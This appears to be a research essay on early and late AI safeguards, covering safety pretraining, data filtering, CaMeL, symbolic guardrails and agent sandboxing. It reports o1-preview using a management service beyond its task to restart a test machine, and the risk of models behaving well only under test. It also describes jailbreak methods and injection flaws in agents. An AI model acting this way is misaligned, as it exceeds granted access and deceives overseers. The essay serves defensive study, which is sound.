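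Training can also help the developer. A model trained on 1,000 examples of hidden instructions may resist others it has never encountered, whereas repairing one buffer overflow does nothing about the next. The developer can measure this resistance on attacks left out of the training, but cannot be sure that it extends to attacks invented later. The number of old flaws in OpenBSD could fall because most repairs stayed in place, but a developer who retrains or replaces a model has less reason to assume that earlier repairs still hold.

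#### Hazards without an attacker

Security engineers distrust testing because attackers look for whatever the tests missed. If the assistant obeys one hidden instruction in a million, that rate is of little use to the company once an attacker has found the right wording and can reuse it.

A missing dose differs from a deliberate attack because nobody is choosing letters to make the assistant omit one, so the error rate in a good test should be close to the rate in use. If a pharmacist checks 10,000 randomly chosen summaries and finds no omissions, the company can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. That rate may not be low enough, and the estimate will not hold if the company starts serving hospitals whose letters look different. But the result is evidence of safety, unlike a failed attack by a tiger team. Anderson's argument for early design is therefore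 weaker for ordinary errors than for deliberate attacks.

Some AI systems fall between the two cases, because a model can find a security gap even when nobody is attacking the system. Williams-King and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret message. When the practice computer failed to start, the model, without being told to, searched the network, found the service that managed the test machines, and used it to start the computer.

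A low error rate in earlier tests would have been poor evidence about such a model, because it was looking for a way to finish its task. Williams-King and colleagues warn that a model might also behave well only when it detects a test, as some malicious programs do when they detect an analyst. Security engineers' distrust of testing is again justified for systems like these. The principle of least privilege also applies. The model could restart the practice computer only because it had access to a management service that its task did not require, and the people who set up the test could have blocked that access without predicting how the model would use it.

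## What early and late safeguards have achieved in AI systems

Researchers can study when to add a safeguard by training several similar versions of a small language model, a kind of test that is impractical with aircraft. Training one such model takes about a week on 32 processors. Since 2025, several groups have trained models that differ mainly in when or how they received safety measures. Others have compared AI agents with and without safeguards in the surrounding software.

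### Safety post-training as a retrofit

Safety post-training is a retrofit to the model, although customers see it as part of the original product because developers carry it out before release. By then, developers have already settled the model's size and structure and used most of its training text.

Post-training does little to remove what a model learned from its pretraining text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has learned to start refusals with an apology may answer in full if an attacker gets it to start with "Sure".

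Even harmless training can weaken safeguards added after pre-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters ordinary pre-training and then safety post-training, after which it complied with few harmful requests. They then trained it on school mathematics problems, and the share of harmful requests it complied with nearly quadrupled, to 38.8 percent.

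O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous topic. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

Organisations often fine-tune models on their own documents, so a hospital could weaken a model's refusals while teaching it the hospital's abbreviations. A developer that keeps control of the model can test it again after fine-tuning and repeat the safety training. Once the weights are public, each user decides whether to take these steps. The models in these two studies were small, and their safety training was probably simpler than a leading developer's, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger systems.

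### Safety measures in the pre-training data

Maini and colleagues also tried to make a model safer before post-training. They had a language model score a sample of web texts for harm, from 0 to 5, and trained classifiers to score the rest. Another language model rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why it is sad. The researchers turned the worst texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned those dialogues into articles on ethics.

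The last measure was a harm label, a special marker inserted at random places in unsafe text. The model learned to predict this marker like any other token, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses those predictions to filter replies. SafeBeam develops several possible replies at once. At each step, it discards the half most likely to produce the marker next and continues with the most probable replies among the rest.

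The researchers added these measures in turn and tested each model after the mathematics training.

| What the model read in pre-training | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 percent |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8 percent |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 percent |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1 percent |
| The same, with refusals and articles on ethics | 20.0 percent |
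| All of these and harm labels, with SafeBeam choosing the words | About 8 percent |

The full set of measures did not noticeably reduce the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, the result in the last row depends on SafeBeam, which affects how the model chooses its words, as well as on its training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights can switch SafeBeam off, so the 20 percent figure is probably a better guide to how a published model would behave.

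Maini and colleagues also compared early and late use of the harm labels. After the mathematics training, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded when the labels had first been introduced in fine-tuning, compared with about 8 percent when they had been used throughout pre-training. This favours the early safeguard, but the model with early labels was trained on far more labelled text. Its 8 percent also matches the result for the full set of measures, so the rewritten text and refusals may explain part of the difference.

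### When to start during pre-training

Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then varied the starting point within pre-training. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They used the rewritten texts, refusals and other measures from the beginning for one model. They trained two others on only safe text at first and introduced the measures after 20 or 60 percent of pre-training. They trained a comparison model on only safe text throughout. All the models later went through the same post-training.

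The researchers tested the models with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most probable. They also used an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model begin its answer with "Sure".

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
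| After post-training | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After harmless mathematics training | About 20 percent in the text; 0 or 20 percent in the chart's caption | 0 percent |
| Against optimised attack strings | Little difference | 20 or 60 percent |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pre-training, which agrees with the earlier result of 43.8 percent.

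The abstract recommends starting at 20 to 60 percent for ordinary sampling and says the benefit is clearest after harmless fine-tuning, but neither the text nor the caption puts the 60 percent start among the best in the fine-tuning test. The discussion also says later starts improve resistance to attack strings, but this benefit appeared only with SafeBeam.

An earlier start also meant more safety data, which makes the results harder to interpret. The measures covered all 600 billion tokens of the first model's training, the last 480 billion for a start at 20 percent, and the last 240 billion for a start at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that timing must matter apart from quantity, because the models with more safety data were not consistently safer.

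That reply rules out the simplest explanation, that more safety data always makes a model safer. But a moderate amount could be best no matter when the model receives it, which would also produce a peak at 20 or 60 percent. The reply is weaker still for SafeBeam, because the model with the most safety data did best in three of the four tests. To separate timing from quantity, researchers could give every model the same 100 billion tokens of safety data and vary only whether they came at the beginning, middle or end.

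Sam and colleagues offer two hypotheses about when to introduce safeguards. The first is that a model may need to learn how language works before it sees safety data, because otherwise it may pick up shallow rules that later training easily removes. The second is that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the label and harmful text, which longer exposure may strengthen. They found some support for the second hypothesis. When labels were present from the start, a simple classifier could more easily tell safe text from harmful text from the model's internal activity.

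The experiment also tests "early" and "late" more narrowly than its title suggests. Every model that received the measures late had trained only on safe text until then, and removing unsafe text is itself a safeguard. No model trained on ordinary web text for 360 billion tokens before receiving the safety data. Even the latest start came well before post-training, when most developers would add refusals. The study therefore helps developers decide how to arrange early safeguards, but it did not measure how much worse it would be to have none until the end.

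The models tested were also far smaller than leading models and did not go through the long reinforcement learning that leading models do. The best starting point could change as models grow, and a developer would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes to find out. The published spread in the results appears to come from sampling each model five times, so it does not show how much a second training run would have changed the ranking.

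### Why removing harmful text can backfire

In both studies, a model trained only on safe text was in some respects less safe than models that learned about harm in a suitable context. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how a model represents ideas.

A language model often represents a concept, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The model has more concepts than independent directions, so the directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to a length of one, Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*. A developer can adjust a concept with an entanglement of 0 without disturbing the others, but adjusting one with an entanglement of 1 also changes the concept that shares its direction.

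In a very small artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with other concepts, and the overlap shrank as researchers added more examples of the rare concept. If the same happens with toxicity, filtering out toxic text leaves the model with a concept of toxicity that overlaps with others, so later attempts to suppress toxic language will also damage harmless abilities.

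Li and colleagues tested this with Olmo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters. They trained versions of it on a constant amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. Models trained on more of these posts produced more toxic output by default. The researchers then identified the direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and steered the activity away from it as the model generated text. With this steering, models trained on some of the posts became less toxic than the model trained on none. The benefit held only up to a certain share of 4chan data, and the researchers do not recommend a share as high as 25 percent.

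The steering worked better because the model had read toxic text in pre-training. This is evidence against a rule that developers should remove every harmful text as early as possible. But the early choice to include toxic text also made the model more dependent on the late safeguard. Someone who obtains the weights and leaves out the steering has a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean text alone.

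### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about technical knowledge. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they used a proxy, a published set of test questions on subjects such as virology that are related to biological threats but fairly harmless in themselves.

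The filter had two stages. First, software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on these subjects. A classifier could then read the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 percent of the total. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

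Researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the papers the filter had tried to keep out. Earlier safeguards of this kind usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training methods withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

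The filter did not need to catch every document to leave the model without much of the knowledge. This is consistent with Feakins and colleagues' view that pre-training data is too large to clean completely.

The protection still has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material would be a greater obstacle, since the papers and test questions for the proxy cost more than $200,000 to prepare. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so the early and late safeguards worked better together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

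Answering multiple-choice questions about virology is also very different from helping someone make a weapon. The models were not trained as chatbots or agents, and they were weaker than other open models of their size. It is unknown whether a filter would still work in a much larger model, which can work out more from the remaining data.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why their result differs from those of Maini and Li. A developer can keep a fact about a particular virus out of the training data because it is precise and appears in few documents, but a model can learn from ordinary language to insult people or comply with harmful requests. Some understanding of these behaviours may help the model avoid them. This hypothesis fits the studies so far, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results.

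The type of hazard may determine how early a developer has to find it. A developer would have to identify a dangerous subject before pre-training begins, but could use post-training to address a new kind of insult in the current model, even if the result is fragile.

These experiments varied when a safeguard was built, but the hazard was known from the start, so they did not test whether developers could have identified it in time. O'Brien and colleagues started with a published set of questions about biological threats, and the two studies of safety data used a published list of harms. To test whether developers can identify hazards early, researchers could ask analysts to list a planned model's hazards before training, seal the list, and compare it a year later with the hazards that testers and users had found.

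### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Developers of AI agents can add safeguards to the software around the model without changing its training. The simplest defence against prompt injection is to add a detector or a warning prompt to an existing agent. Many such defences have failed against attacks adapted to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that special prompts and extra training offer no formal guarantee.

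CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead changes what incoming text can do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the person named in some meeting notes.

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, finds the address and sends the report to it.
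2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and is the only component that can use the tools.
3. A second model reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can make it return the wrong address but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before sending the report, it applies a written policy to the recipient and the data, then allows or blocks the action.

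The first three steps resemble the divided e-mail assistant, which also keeps incoming text from determining what happens next. The fourth addresses a gap in that design: a hidden line could still put the clinic letters into a message to the accountant. CaMeL can block the message because the accountant is not on the list of people who may read the letters. Someone still has to write a policy that permits the right people, and a wrong policy could leak data or block useful work.

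*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) compares CaMeL with three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes prompt injections. One defence gives the agent only the tools it seems to need, another marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and the third repeats the user's request after that text. CaMeL was substantially more secure than any of them, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while the agent completed a comparable number of tasks.

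The drawback is likely to be greater when the plan has to depend on what the agent reads, such as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an e-mail. CaMeL also does not make the second model read more accurately, so it would not stop summaries from omitting doses.

Developers can build CaMeL around an existing model, so they can adopt it early in the agent's design even though the model has already been trained. Its advantage over a detector therefore comes from where it places the security boundary, and planning it before the model was trained would not in itself have made it more secure.

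### Enforcing rules in ordinary code

Some agents can become much safer with smaller changes. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied "symbolic guardrails", which are checks in ordinary code that block an action when it breaks a stated rule. The team includes the three researchers who applied hazard analysis to the trail-recommending chatbot. In one example, an airline agent's instructions forbid it to cancel a flight that the customer has already taken, but the agent can still do so because the cancellation tool does not check the rule. A guardrail looks up the flight and rejects the cancellation.

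One study examined the rules for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74 percent). Nearly all of these needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's name. Five needed more complex methods, such as controlling the order of actions or tracking where data goes.

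The researchers then ran the agents with and without guardrails. In both cases, the agent's instructions included the full set of rules.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52 percent | 36 percent | 48 percent |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20 percent | 68 percent | 70 percent |
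| Car, GPT-5 | 21 percent | 59 percent | 72 percent |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23 percent | 59 percent | 67 percent |

With guardrails, no run broke an enforceable rule, but this was certain in advance because the code blocks every such action. The agents also completed no fewer tasks, which is more informative. Developers often fear that safeguards will make an agent less useful, as a third of the IBM developers said. When a guardrail blocked an action, the agent received a message explaining which rule the action would have broken, and it could often try again in a permitted way. The gains for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, while those for the airline agents were too small to rule out chance.

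Hong and colleagues retrofitted these guardrails by wrapping checks around tools that other people had released. For six of the airline agent's 16 tools, they also had to ask for extra information, such as the customer's identity, before the check could work. The study therefore shows that late safeguards are not always weak or hard to add. The programming was modest, though a company with many outside customers might find it harder to change its tools in this way.

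The retrofit worked because someone could state the rules exactly. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the safety and security of agents and found that 61 percent gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24 percent gave only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", a word that a programmer cannot turn into a check. For the medical assistant, which had no published safety rules, the researchers generated some with a language model and others with an automated form of STPA. The STPA tool produced 5,138 candidates, from which they drew a small sample without expert review. An expert would probably have chosen different rules, so the 74 percent figure applies to these three agents and is not a general rate.

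Code could not enforce the remaining rules, which concerned tone, prohibited inventing information, or left the agent to judge what a customer meant. An agent that reads medical letters will have many such rules, and for these the developer still has to rely on the model, a second model that checks the first, or a person.

### Protection borrowed from operating systems

The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its tasks change from one request to the next. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a permanent agent keeps the user's personal details and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent receives only the details it needs and communicates with outside services through a filter. It disappears when the task is finished, along with any false instruction it received from, for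 example, a travel website.

In this design, fixed rules check messages to and from the outside world, but the component that decides which details a task needs learns its policy from experience, so it may learn to share a passport number when a date of birth would have been enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore use several layers, so that one mistake does not necessarily expose everything.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the language model like an untrusted user of a shared computer. The software that runs the agent acts as the operating system and should control which files and tools the model can access. They tested four agents already in use, of the same general type as OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can install skills written by strangers. OpenClaw had accumulated more than 100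 published vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025.

Several of the agents' protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the text that the model reads before it acts. All four also ran their file access controls with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may also get past the controls.

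One of the four, IronClaw, belongs to a group of agents whose developers made security a main aim of the design, but it still had both weaknesses. Deciding early to take security seriously does not help much if the designers choose the wrong boundaries. IronClaw's designers could have found both weaknesses by drawing a diagram of who controls what.

Another, NemoClaw, puts an existing agent inside a restricted environment. Pirch and colleagues explain that developers build such wrappers because adding security to the agent itself is "difficult and error-prone", and a new agent would lack the features people want. A wrapper can keep an agent out of a folder or off a network, whatever text the model has read. But it does not separate the user's words from a stranger's once both are in the model's context, so it cannot stop an injected instruction from causing the agent to misuse the folders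 and tools it is allowed to reach.
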